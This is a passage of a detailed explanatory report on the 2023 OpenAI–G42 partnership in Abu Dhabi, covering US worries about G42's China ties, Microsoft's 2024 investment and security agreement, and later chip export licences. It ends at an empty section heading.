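# The OpenAI–G42 partnership of October 2023 in the United Arab Emirates

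## What OpenAI and G42 agreed in October 2023

On 18 October 2023 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, announced a partnership to bring OpenAI's models to organisations in the United Arab Emirates and the region. G42 was to build products on the models for customers in finance, energy, healthcare and government, and the models were to run in the data centres of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Within six weeks Fortune (2023) relayed reports that US officials wanted G42 to break with its Chinese partners. OpenAI and G42 were still working together in November 2026, when *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a multi-year deal between the two companies and Abu Dhabi's state oil company.

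Most of what the public knows about the 2023 agreement comes from a press release of about 300 words that G42 (2023) issued from Dubai. In *ChatGPT maker OpenAI teams up with Abu Dhabi's G42*, an article for the Emirati newspaper The National, Cabral reported that the two companies' chief executives, Sam Altman and Peng Xiao, signed the partnership the same day on the sidelines of Gitex Global, a technology fair. Neither company published the signed document.

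### The parties

G42 is a private holding company established in 2018 with close ties to the government of Abu Dhabi. Bajwa, who covered the deal for Reuters, wrote that the emirate founded G42 and that Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, backs it. Silver Lake, an American investment firm, bought a substantial stake in April 2021 on undisclosed terms. G42's board at the time included Mubadala's chief executive and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department (Silver Lake, 2021). Microsoft later took a minority stake (Microsoft, 2024).

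Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42. He is a brother of the UAE's president, has been the country's national security adviser since 2016, and became a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi in March 2023. The Abu Dhabi Media Office still listed him as chairman when the board met to review 2025. Peng Xiao runs the company. According to a profile by Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, he previously held senior technology posts at the American software firm MicroStrategy and sits on the council that develops Abu Dhabi's AI policy. A foreign company that signed with G42 was therefore dealing with a commercial supplier and, indirectly, with the people who made the emirate's policy.

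By 2021 G42 was selling AI and cloud services for hospitals, oil and gas, utilities, finance, schools and aviation, and it had worked with Abu Dhabi's health department on the response to COVID-19. At the same Gitex fair, G42 merged three of its businesses (a cloud provider, an IT services firm and the AI developer Inception) into a new unit, Core42, to sell cloud computing and generative AI to governments and large companies. Core42 seems best suited to offer products built on OpenAI's models, although the press release does not mention Core42.

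G42 also had a language model of its own. At the end of August 2023, Inception, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the Californian chip company Cerebras had released Jais, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion parameters. Their main difficulty was a shortage of Arabic text. According to *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), they collected about 55 billion tokens of Arabic (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads), added some 18 billion by machine translation from English, and used the combined text 1.6 times over to reach 116 billion. They added 232 billion tokens of English and 46 billion of program code. They also built a new vocabulary, because the one from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits an average Arabic word into more than four pieces, while the Jais vocabulary keeps it nearly whole. G42's *Meet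 Jais, The World's Most Advanced Arabic LLM* listed First Abu Dhabi Bank, the oil company ADNOC and the foreign ministry among the first users. A successor, *Jais 2* (2026), has 70 billion parameters.

In 2023, OpenAI was a capped-profit company, which limited its investors' returns, and a non-profit governed it. Microsoft had invested in 2019 and 2021 and added a multibillion-dollar sum in January 2023. When OpenAI (2023) announced that investment, it confirmed that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would remain the exclusive cloud provider for all its research, products and programming interfaces, and Microsoft (2023) described the arrangement in the same way. This exclusivity largely explains the structure of the G42 deal. While it remained in force, OpenAI could not install its models on G42's servers, and anything it offered in the Gulf had to run on Azure.

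### Weights, inference and chips

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Computer Weekly's *The world's most advanced Arabic LLM is now available on open source* compares them to the coefficients in a series of equations. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer, who can't see what they do with it or switch it off. Inception put the weights of Jais online for anyone to download, while OpenAI kept those of GPT-4, its best model at the time, private.

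Inference means running the finished model. Chips use the model's weights to calculate an answer to each question. Every request uses computing power, so a service with many users needs a large stock of advanced chips for as long as it operates. A customer who buys inference receives the answers but not the weights.

The US government controls exports of the chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, because it said they could help China's military. Buyers in other countries could ship the chips onward, so on 17 October 2023, one day before OpenAI and G42 presented their partnership, the department announced that it would extend the requirement to the UAE and other countries. Once that rule took effect, any plan to answer requests in the UAE on newly imported chips of this class depended on permission from the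 US government.

### The announced terms

G42 named financial services, energy, healthcare and public services as the partnership's sectors. It chose them because it already worked in them, and all four had also appeared in a memorandum it signed with Microsoft six months earlier, according to ANI's *G42 teams up with Microsoft to explore acceleration of UAE's digital transformation*. The OpenAI deal thus supplied models for a sales plan already under way.

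OpenAI agreed to work with G42 to develop products faster and to help organisations apply the models to their particular needs. The release does not specify a budget or a number of engineers, and it does not mention an Arabic version of the models. Altman spoke only of solutions that would suit "the nuances of the region", which could mean anything from a specially trained model to a set of instructions for the standard one.

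G42's main task was to use its products to make it easier for organisations to integrate OpenAI's models into their existing systems. For a hospital or bank, this is usually the laborious part of adopting a language model, because someone has to connect the model to internal documents and decide which employees may see which records.

The last term, on hardware, is the least clearly worded. G42 promised to "prioritize its substantial AI infrastructure capacity" to support OpenAI's local and regional inference on Azure data centres. The Circuit's *G42 partners with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT tools to the Middle East* took this to mean that G42 would provide capacity for OpenAI. Bajwa read it in nearly the opposite way, as meaning that G42 would use Microsoft's data centres as part of its own infrastructure.

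A September 2023 agreement between G42 and Microsoft makes the first reading more likely. The two companies announced that Azure would expand in the UAE through Khazna Data Centers, a joint venture of G42 and the telecoms company e&. Khazna had nine sites in the country and six more under development, according to Data Center Dynamics. G42 could therefore keep its promise by reserving buildings and electricity for Microsoft, which would install and run the machines. G42 might also have meant to supply its own chips. OpenAI and G42 gave no figure in megawatts, chips or dollars, so outsiders cannot check whether G42 kept its promise.

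### One request from a bank

Suppose a bank in Abu Dhabi bought an AI assistant for its branch staff from G42, and the product used Microsoft's standard service for OpenAI's models on the terms that applied in 2023.

A bank employee asks, in Arabic, whether a customer who has just changed jobs still qualifies for a home loan. At this point the bank holds all the data but has no copy of the model. The question, the customer's file and the lending rules are on its own computers or in a cloud it rents.

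G42's software receives the question, finds the relevant passages in the rules and the file, and combines them into a prompt, the text given to the model. The announcement does not specify where this software runs. If it runs in the bank's own Azure account, G42 supplies the program but does not need to see the file. If it runs on G42's cloud, the customer's details pass through G42's machines, and G42 could keep a record of them.

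The prompt then goes to Azure, where Microsoft holds the model's weights and runs the chips, possibly in a building that Khazna owns. OpenAI made the model but takes no part in the exchange, and the June 2023 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* states that OpenAI cannot access prompts or answers. Automatic filters check both for harmful content. Microsoft stores both for up to thirty days, in the region where the customer set up the service, so that its employees can investigate suspected misuse. Customers with sensitive data can apply to be exempted from this storage.

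The answer returns through G42's software to the employee's screen, and the model retains nothing of the conversation. It is unclear who held the Azure account and whether the product used Microsoft's service or OpenAI's own API. Microsoft gives its assurances to the account holder, so if G42 held the account, G42 rather than the bank chose the region and could ask for the exemption. The press release mentions OpenAI's inference but not Microsoft's service. OpenAI also ran ChatGPT and its API on Azure, and a product that used this API would have sent the bank's prompts to OpenAI.

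In October 2023 the request would probably have left the country as well. *Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service is now available in new regions*, by Chambers, gives an early list of nine regions for the service, none of them in the Middle East. On 2 November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promised to launch the service from UAE data centres before the end of the month, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella highlights UAE's advancing AI ecosystem*. The following February, an anonymous customer asked why the option was missing in *AzureOpenAI not available in UAE North Region* (2024), a thread on Microsoft's support forum. A Microsoft employee replied that access there was "extremely limited" and not yet open to the public. G42 may have had access, but no source establishes this.

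### What the companies did not disclose

The companies did not disclose financial terms, as both Bajwa and Verdict noted, and neither immediately answered Reuters' questions. It is also unclear which way the money flowed, since G42 would presumably pay to use the models while somebody paid G42 for its capacity. The release does not state the partnership's duration or name any customers. First Abu Dhabi Bank and ADNOC had signed up for Jais, so they are plausible candidates, but that is only an inference.

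G42 did not claim to be OpenAI's only partner in the region, and full exclusivity soon looked unlikely. In the Gulf that November, Nadella presented a Saudi airline that was planning a travel assistant on GPT-4 through Azure. Other organisations could evidently get the models from Microsoft without going through G42. The companies also did not say whether G42 had earlier access or a better price.

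They announced no security conditions either. The release contains nothing on know-your-customer checks (checks on who is buying and using a computing service), who could enter the data halls, or whose equipment G42 could use alongside Microsoft's. The signed document or Microsoft's ordinary contracts may have included such conditions.

There is also no mention of a right for G42 to hold model weights. The reliance on Azure suggests it had no such right, because G42 could sell products based on the models without having a copy. But running the models in the UAE would require a copy of the weights on machines there, even if only Microsoft controlled those machines. OpenAI would then depend on Microsoft's security in the country to protect its commercial secrets, which is a larger commitment than selling model outputs from servers in Europe or the United States.

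### What each side stood to gain

Immediate revenue cannot have been the main attraction for OpenAI. *G42 and OpenAI launch regional partnership* (Hancock, 2023) quotes a strategist at the Swiss bank UBS who put AI revenue opportunities in the Middle East at "a few hundred million dollars" in 2022, against $28 billion worldwide. The forecasts were much better. Cabral cites an estimate by the consultancy Strategy& that generative AI would bring the Gulf states about $23.5 billion in economic benefits by 2030. Altman pointed to G42's knowledge of its industries, and on a visit to Abu Dhabi in June he had praised the Emirates' willingness to explore the technology. A local partner with government clients could provide access that a San Francisco company would have found hard to get alone.

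Data centre capacity inside the UAE was also commercially valuable. When Microsoft opened its first data centres there, it argued that storing data locally would help government bodies and companies comply with local regulations. A ministry or bank that could not send records abroad could not become a customer until OpenAI's models ran in the UAE.

G42 gained access to much stronger models than it had built. Sahu and colleagues claimed that Jais beat existing open models in Arabic and was competitive in English with open models of similar size, but they did not claim that it matched GPT-4. With OpenAI's models, G42 could offer its clients the best available system and keep Jais for those who wanted to run a model themselves. This commercial reason seems sufficient to explain the partnership, which Xiao described more loftily as "a convergence of value and vision".

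Microsoft did not sign the agreement but stood to earn from it, since requests to OpenAI's models ran on Azure whichever company had sold the product. When Nadella visited in November, Microsoft announced that G42's Jais model would also be available through Azure.

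## Why US officials worried about G42's ties to China

The White House warned G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, about China four months before OpenAI signed with the company. When he visited the United States in June 2023, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies. Huawei, a maker of telecoms and computing equipment, is under US sanctions because American officials believe it has ties to China's military, which it denies. According to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*, a summary of New York Times reporting, officials feared that G42 could pass advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government.

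US officials had been uneasy about the UAE for some time. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, US authorities revealed in 2021 that China was building a military facility at Abu Dhabi's Khalifa Port, close to an air base that American forces use. The UAE insisted that the site was civilian and claimed to have stopped the work, but the discovery helped derail its purchase of American F-35 fighters. The main Emirati telecoms company had also hired Huawei in 2019 to build its 5G towers, despite American objections.

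### How American technology could have reached China

A company in G42's position could have let American technology reach China as chips, computing time, copied model weights, or know-how and data. Under the terms announced in October 2023, OpenAI sent G42 no chips or model weights, but the partnership could have exposed know-how and data from the start, and computing time to a small extent.

One danger was that some of the advanced processors G42 bought for a data centre in Abu Dhabi could be smuggled to a buyer in China who could not have obtained a licence. G42 was already turning to Nvidia and Cerebras for new machines in 2023, so this danger existed with or without OpenAI. It would become much more serious if Washington approved large shipments.

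A Chinese customer could also use the chips remotely. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS by scholars who visited the country in late 2024, notes that computing power can be diverted in this way even if the hardware stays secure. Training a large model remotely would require G42 to have many advanced chips to rent out, which again depended on later exports. But the OpenAI deal made a smaller version of this possible immediately. A Chinese affiliate that used one of G42's products would get answers from OpenAI's models without importing anything, and enough of those answers can help train a rival model.

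Anyone who breaks into the servers that hold a model's weights, or works there with the right access, can copy them. The US government can stop future chip shipments to a buyer it no longer trusts, but it cannot take back copied weights. This risk arose only once Microsoft put OpenAI's models on machines in the UAE, which it had apparently not yet done in October 2023. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has proposed restricting access to the weights of closed models with military uses in any country that hosts Huawei's cloud computing.

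Know-how and data can be transferred without a shipment for export officials to inspect. G42's engineers would learn how to adapt OpenAI's models by working with the company on products, and clients' records might pass through G42's machines. An engineer who later moved to a Chinese affiliate would take that experience along. G42 would probably learn only a modest amount this way, since connecting a finished model to a bank's files teaches engineers little about how to train one.

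### What officials told the press in 2023

The New York Times published its report on 27 November 2023, less than six weeks after the OpenAI announcement. According to The Decoder's summary, the CIA had written a classified profile of G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, whose conclusions are not public. Two officials familiar with intelligence reports described a warning that G42's Chinese business could give the Chinese government the genetic data of millions of Americans and others. CIA director William Burns and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo were among those who had raised the matter with the Emiratis, and possible sanctions had been discussed.

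This is good evidence that senior officials were worried, but weaker evidence about what G42 had done, because the sources were anonymous, the documents were secret, and the officials described a danger rather than a known leak.

G42 did not dispute that it had used Chinese equipment. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, said the company had been talking to Microsoft since late 2022 about replacing a "legacy technology supplier", and that its operations complied with regulations. Xiao answered questions at a conference in Abu Dhabi two days after the report. In *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, Gordon (2023) writes that Xiao promised G42 would keep any American data safe. Xiao also acknowledged a risk in reselling someone else's model, saying that once data or models reach a customer, "you don't have that type of control anymore".

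In the same week, The Wire China, a news magazine, published findings from Chinese corporate records. G42 had two subsidiaries in China, in Shanghai and Beijing. G42's chief investment officer ran both. He had earlier been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI company that the US sanctioned in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs. Xiao was vice-chairman of a 3D-printing firm in Guangzhou in which G42 had invested. He was also executive director of the Beijing branch of Pegasus, a subsidiary of DarkMatter, the Emirati surveillance company he had worked for before G42. Corporate records are stronger evidence than anonymous briefings because readers can check them more easily. They show who owned and managed the companies, but not whether any technology changed hands.

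OpenAI and Microsoft did not respond to The Wire China's questions. OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on G42's links to China since then. It is unclear whether the US government had told OpenAI of its concerns before Altman signed.

### The letter to the commerce secretary

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the select committee, asked Raimondo to consider adding G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that cannot receive controlled US goods without a licence. The 13 included Inception, the developer of Jais. Gallagher asked for a detailed explanation by 2 February if Commerce decided against listing any of them.

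The summary by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), names Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI as companies whose business with G42 exposed them to intellectual property theft directed by the party. In the letter, which the committee also released in 2024, Gallagher warned that the companies' hardware and software were at "significant risk for diversion" to G42's affiliates in China. He also feared that Huawei could rent advanced computing through G42, and that BGI, a Chinese genetics group with subsidiaries on the Entity List, might use G42's computers to analyse data it had gathered on Americans. He asked for an investigation of research ties between G42, an Abu Dhabi university and a company that came out of Carnegie Mellon University.

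Gallagher relied on unspecified "documents reviewed by the Committee" and on press articles, including some in The New York Times and The Wire China, so his letter only partly corroborates those articles. He did not describe a chip or a model that had reached China through G42. His closest example was a former UCLA scientist who, he wrote, had done Pentagon-funded research while enrolled in a Chinese state recruitment programme, had then founded a laboratory in Beijing, and had worked with Inception on joint projects.

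G42 replied on 11 January. In a statement quoted in AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024), the company categorically denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its military industry. It said that partnerships with some Chinese companies were standard practice in the business, and that since 2022 its strategy had been "not to engage with Chinese companies" in advanced technologies.

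That last claim is hard to reconcile with G42's activities at the time. Bloomberg (2023) reported in March that G42's investment fund, 42XFund, had in recent months bought more than $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In the same month, according to The Washington Institute, G42 again partnered with BGI on a programme to sequence Emirati genomes. G42 could argue that a minority shareholding is not technological cooperation, but that argument would be harder to make about the genome programme.

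### Removing the hardware and selling the shares

In December 2023, before Gallagher's letter, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Huawei equipment and buy American hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he said, as Confino (2023) reported for Fortune in *‘We cannot work with both sides’*. He also gave a commercial reason, saying of Chinese companies in AI that "they're not leaders in this domain".

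There is fairly good evidence that G42 removed Huawei equipment. Microsoft officials told the CSIS scholars that their staff had watched workers strip out and discard the machines. In June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, gave the government's view on the record, calling Microsoft's replacement of Huawei "generally a positive development" (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment in UAE AI*).

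The value of the Chinese hardware G42 removed is less certain. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth, and another admitted that much of it had already lost considerable value. A later account, based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, puts the Huawei equipment at $150 million. The larger figure covers all Chinese suppliers and may reflect the original purchase price, which could explain part of the gap, but no public audit has settled the question. CSIS also notes that the telecoms company e&, which owned 40 per cent of Khazna as of 2021, signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 covering e&'s own data centres. CSIS could not tell whether this work might affect any data centres that American companies run.

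G42's sale of its Chinese shares looks less convincing. In February 2024 the 42XFund said it had sold all its investments in China. Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). A G42 representative later told CSIS that the company had "willingly" disposed of its stakes in the Chinese companies ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023.

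In July 2024, however, Bloomberg (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Abu Dhabi investment firm Lunate had taken over management of the 42XFund, including its stakes in units of ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private firm, Royal Group, is the majority owner of that company and also G42's parent. Lunate declined to comment. The CSIS scholars concluded that the transfer looked like "more of a reorganization than true divestment".

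Bloomberg's evidence seems to support that view, since the same man still oversaw the shares after G42 transferred them to Lunate. G42 may not have broken a promise, because Bloomberg could not establish what it had agreed to do with its Chinese assets. A small stake in ByteDance also does not give ByteDance access to G42's servers, so removing Huawei's machines did more for security than selling shares could. The transfer matters mainly because Washington had to take much of what G42 said on trust, and a public statement had made the separation seem more complete than it was. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) raised G42's Chinese links again that month in a letter about Microsoft's investment.

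### The missile allegation

On 25 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had obtained information in 2022 that G42 had supplied Huawei with technology that China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two of the newspaper's sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. American officials believed the longer range would give Chinese pilots more time to target US aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

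G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources with "questionable motive and intent" (The Week, *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech*, 2025). Even if the intelligence was accurate, it was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the software, and the UAE may not have broken any law. It is also unclear exactly what G42 handed over and whether any of it was American. Four days after the news broke, *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (FDD, 2025) still described G42's role as "unconfirmed", though the FDD, a think tank, wanted the US government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

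This allegation describes a transfer that is supposed to have happened, unlike the reports of 2023 and Gallagher's letter. It concerns know-how, which chip licences do little to control and which the OpenAI partnership was most likely to expose. It also helps to explain why the American warnings in 2023 were so urgent, because officials would have had this information when Sullivan met Sheikh Tahnoon. But the allegation comes from anonymous people describing secret intelligence three years later, and no government has published that intelligence.

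### The CIA officer in Abu Dhabi

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal described how the US government had tried to find out for itself whether G42 was trustworthy. The fullest summary in another outlet is *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American super-technologies*, by the Belarusian news organisation Nasha Niva. It begins in spring 2023, when Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that he would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June the Americans gave the sheikh a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm G42's break with its Chinese partners, and he agreed. Estevez later judged that G42 was keeping its commitments, but others in the administration doubted it, and the White House turned to the CIA.

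The CIA sent Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than two decades of service, to run its station in Abu Dhabi under cover of a post at the US embassy. Burns introduced him to Sheikh Tahnoon as one of the Americans working to free the hostages Hamas took on 7 October 2023, so the two can hardly have met long before OpenAI signed with G42. Gannon examined the company's leadership, partnerships and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post, and also helped convey to the Emiratis what Washington wanted. Xiao offered the Americans access to G42's data centres and employees.

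When US intelligence found facts that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon informally told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared. G42 may have corrected its behaviour, as the Americans had asked. But the warnings also showed G42 what US intelligence could detect, so the problems may only have become harder to find. The contradictions suggest that some of Xiao's promises were untrue when he made them.

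US officials remained divided over the results. Those on the National Security Council who favoured working with the UAE tended to distrust the CIA's analysts and asked Gannon for his personal opinion instead. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path To Advanced AI Chips* reports that other policymakers feared the United States was giving up one of its greatest technological advantages to a country they did not fully trust. Gannon has since left the CIA and helps American businesses in the Emirates, which gives him an interest in how people remember his earlier judgement but does not discredit it.

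The Chinese state newspaper Global Times argued in *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (环球时报, 2026) that American spies had searched at length and found only normal business between G42 and China, and that "national security" was a pretext for unfair competition. The reported contradictions between Xiao's promises and US intelligence findings weaken the first claim. The second is partly about US motives, and Chhabra did openly welcome Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei.

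### Would a refusal have pushed the UAE towards Beijing?

Supporters of cooperation argued that if the United States shut the UAE out, Abu Dhabi would buy from China and Washington would lose all influence over what happened there. An Emirati official told the CSIS scholars that the country had to get advanced technology from somewhere. A senior Microsoft representative told them that Huawei was exploiting American delays in approving chips "to the extreme", and pointed to the company's top-level sponsorship of the Gitex fair in October 2024. The threat was credible because the UAE had already chosen Huawei for 5G.

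In June 2024, at Sheikh Tahnoon's estate outside Washington, Xiao gave a presentation on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, to American officials from both camps. He warned that without cooperation with G42, DeepSeek's work could soon threaten American leadership. According to Nasha Niva, the officials began to argue among themselves in front of the Emiratis. Many thought Xiao was exaggerating until DeepSeek's release shocked Silicon Valley seven months later.

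Yet the UAE's main problem was getting enough advanced chips for the very large data centres it wanted to build, and good Chinese models would not have solved it. US export controls limited both the quality and the number of the AI chips China could make, so China was a poor substitute for the United States as a supplier. Emirati officials also repeatedly told the CSIS scholars that they were willing to drop Chinese AI technology chiefly because they believed the United States was ahead, and Xiao had said much the same in December 2023. The United States therefore had more room to insist on conditions than the warnings about losing the UAE implied.

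## Microsoft's 2024 investment, its safeguards and the chip licences

In mid-April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. The two companies also signed a binding security agreement after consulting the US and UAE governments, so a contract between private firms included some of the conditions Washington wanted. Export licences for advanced chips followed, first for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE and, from November 2025, for G42.

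### The April 2024 deal

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, and both companies promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers in the UAE and the wider region. Microsoft did not disclose what percentage of G42 it was buying or how much each company would put into the fund.

The investment strengthened the partnership that OpenAI and G42 had announced six months earlier. The partnership already relied on Azure to run OpenAI's models, but G42 could have run its own software on its own machines. Once G42 moved its infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud would handle more of each customer's request. In March 2024, for example, First Abu Dhabi Bank agreed to move its data centre to Azure and to use a Core42 product, also built on Azure, that is meant to keep the bank's data compliant with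 UAE rules.

No source shows that either deal caused the other. Microsoft's 2024 announcement calls the investment an expansion of the company's partnership with G42 and does not mention OpenAI. Two months later Lim listed OpenAI among G42's American partners without connecting the two deals. Microsoft (2025) dated the start of its AI initiative in the UAE to roughly spring 2023, some months before OpenAI signed. Both deals may have grown out of that initiative, since both depended on Azure.

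### What the security agreement covers

The companies called their contract the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA), although no government is a party to it. It requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards in four areas, which correspond fairly closely to the ways American technology could have reached China.

Cybersecurity and physical security protect chips from theft and model weights from copying. The weights were harder to protect. In May 2024 Smith told Reuters that nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running, and that promising methods were at least a year away (*Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, Free Malaysia Today). Microsoft was considering keeping the chips and weights in a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre that few people could enter.

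The commitments on export controls and technology transfer address the resale of chips and the leakage of know-how. G42 must follow US regulations as they change. In May 2024, no US regulation restricted the export of AI models, so this promise protected chips better than model weights. Microsoft would probably also struggle to check whether G42 engineers pass on what they learn to people at other companies.

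Data protection concerns the records that pass through G42's products, including the health and genetic data that worried American officials. Responsible AI concerns how customers use the models. The companies have not published their rules for either, so it is unclear whether the agreement limits, for instance, the use of OpenAI's models for surveillance.

Know-your-customer checks are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power remotely. Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 would find out who was using Microsoft's technology and would not let Chinese firms train AI models on it. They did not mention a ban on Chinese firms using finished models such as OpenAI's, although the agreement's unpublished text may contain one.

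### Who enforces it

Under their agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it does not have to rely on Emirati courts. Microsoft said that it could then seize G42's assets in many countries. Neither the size of the penalties nor the text of the agreement is public, although Microsoft says it consulted Republicans and Democrats in Congress while drafting the agreement.

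This gives Microsoft a conflict of interest. It owns part of G42, its president sits on G42's board, and G42 brings customers to Azure, so a severe penalty would hurt Microsoft too. But Microsoft needs the Commerce Department's permission to ship chips and would risk losing it if it ignored a breach. The threat of losing licences is probably a stronger incentive for both companies than arbitration.

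The US government's role was loosely defined at the start. Smith described the provisions for Commerce's approval as "informal" and said that with Raimondo as commerce secretary "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something". That may have worked while she held the office, but an informal understanding gives her successors little to enforce.

### The second phase

Smith also told Reuters that the deal could move to a second phase, in which Microsoft would export advanced chips and model weights. The Commerce Department would have to approve this phase, and Smith gave no firm timetable for it. Microsoft executives said that the companies might later take the technology to other countries, such as Turkey and Egypt. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had still not received a comprehensive briefing.

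On 10 July 2024 McCaul and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor as chairman of the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Sullivan at the White House. They asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, to examine G42's ties to the party and the Chinese military before the partnership went further. In the letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published, they also asked for an estimate of the risk that hardware or "intangibles" such as engineering advances would reach China. The chairmen accepted that Microsoft would restrict sensitive transfers in the first phase but wanted much stronger safeguards for the second.

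It is unclear whether the council wrote the assessment or whether the companies formally began a second phase. But much of what Smith had described happened. Microsoft imported the chips, and by November 2025 it was using them to provide access to models from OpenAI and others, which required keeping copies of their weights in the country. As far as anyone has disclosed, Microsoft kept control of the copies and did not give them to G42.

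### Chips that Microsoft runs

In December 2024 Axios' *Scoop* reported that the US government had approved the export of advanced AI chips to a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE. One of its sources said the approval came in September, about two months after the chairmen's letter. The sources could not confirm the type or maker of the chips.

Anonymous sources described the licence's conditions to Axios. Microsoft had to deny access to anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China, anyone physically in China, and Chinese government personnel. The ban also covered people from other countries under US arms embargoes and those on the Entity List or under Treasury sanctions. Nobody from the embargoed countries could have a model trained at the site. These conditions overlap with the IGAA but carry more weight because they are part of a US government licence. Microsoft and the Commerce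 Department declined to comment.

Microsoft later said that, under licences from the Biden administration, it had accumulated computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips, using a mixture of A100s and the newer H100s and H200s. It said the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025, in the form of GB300s, a much more powerful Nvidia product. This raised the permitted total to 81,900 A100-equivalents, about 3.8 times what Microsoft had before, though some of the new chips may have arrived later.

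News reports sometimes misreported these figures. Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) referred to more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, but there must be far fewer GB300s, because each does the work of several A100s. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025) stated that the licences nearly tripled Microsoft's computing power in the country, but they raised the total to 3.8 times the old stock. The new chips alone come to 2.8 times the old stock, which may explain the mistake.

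Smith told Semafor that Microsoft had nearly run out of capacity in the UAE when the licences were granted. The need for American permission therefore limited how many people there could use OpenAI's models on local machines. The 2023 partnership had promised to support such local inference.

### Chips that G42 buys

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the US and UAE governments reached a preliminary understanding on much larger chip exports. According to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, it reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. The UAE promised large investments in the United States in return. Exports still required licences, however, and six months later the Commerce Department had issued them only to Microsoft, while G42 was still waiting for its own.

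On 19 November 2025 the US Department of Commerce authorised chip sales to G42 itself and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Under its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each company may buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Many reports put G42's share at 35,000 Blackwell chips, but the limit is on computing power, so G42 could reach it with a different number of other chips.

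G42's figure of 35,000 is measured in GB300s and Microsoft's 81,900 in A100s, so the two cannot be added. The authorisations would be equal if a GB300 had the computing power of about 2.3 A100s. It has considerably more, so G42 received permission to buy more computing power at once than Microsoft had obtained under two administrations.

| Decision | Who receives the chips | Amount |
|---|---|---|
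| Biden-era licences | Microsoft | 21,500 A100-equivalents |
| September 2025 licences | Microsoft | 60,400 A100-equivalents |
| November 2025 authorisation | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents |
| July 2026 rule | G42 and Core42 | No licence needed and no stated limit, until 6 April 2027 |

Who buys the chips matters for security. An American company decides who enters the building and who rents the machines when Microsoft runs the chips, but G42 makes those decisions for chips it buys, and the US government has to rely on inspections and reports to learn what happens. The Commerce Department made its approval depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them, and was still discussing them with the companies when it announced the decision. It is unclear whether the IGAA applies to machines that G42 buys without Microsoft.

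In February 2026 G42 announced its own rules for protecting American chips, the Assurance Compute Framework, as part of a State Department programme on AI supply chains. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first chips under the 2025 agreement arrived in May 2026. Middle East AI News, which reported the remark, did not say who received them.

### The July 2026 rule

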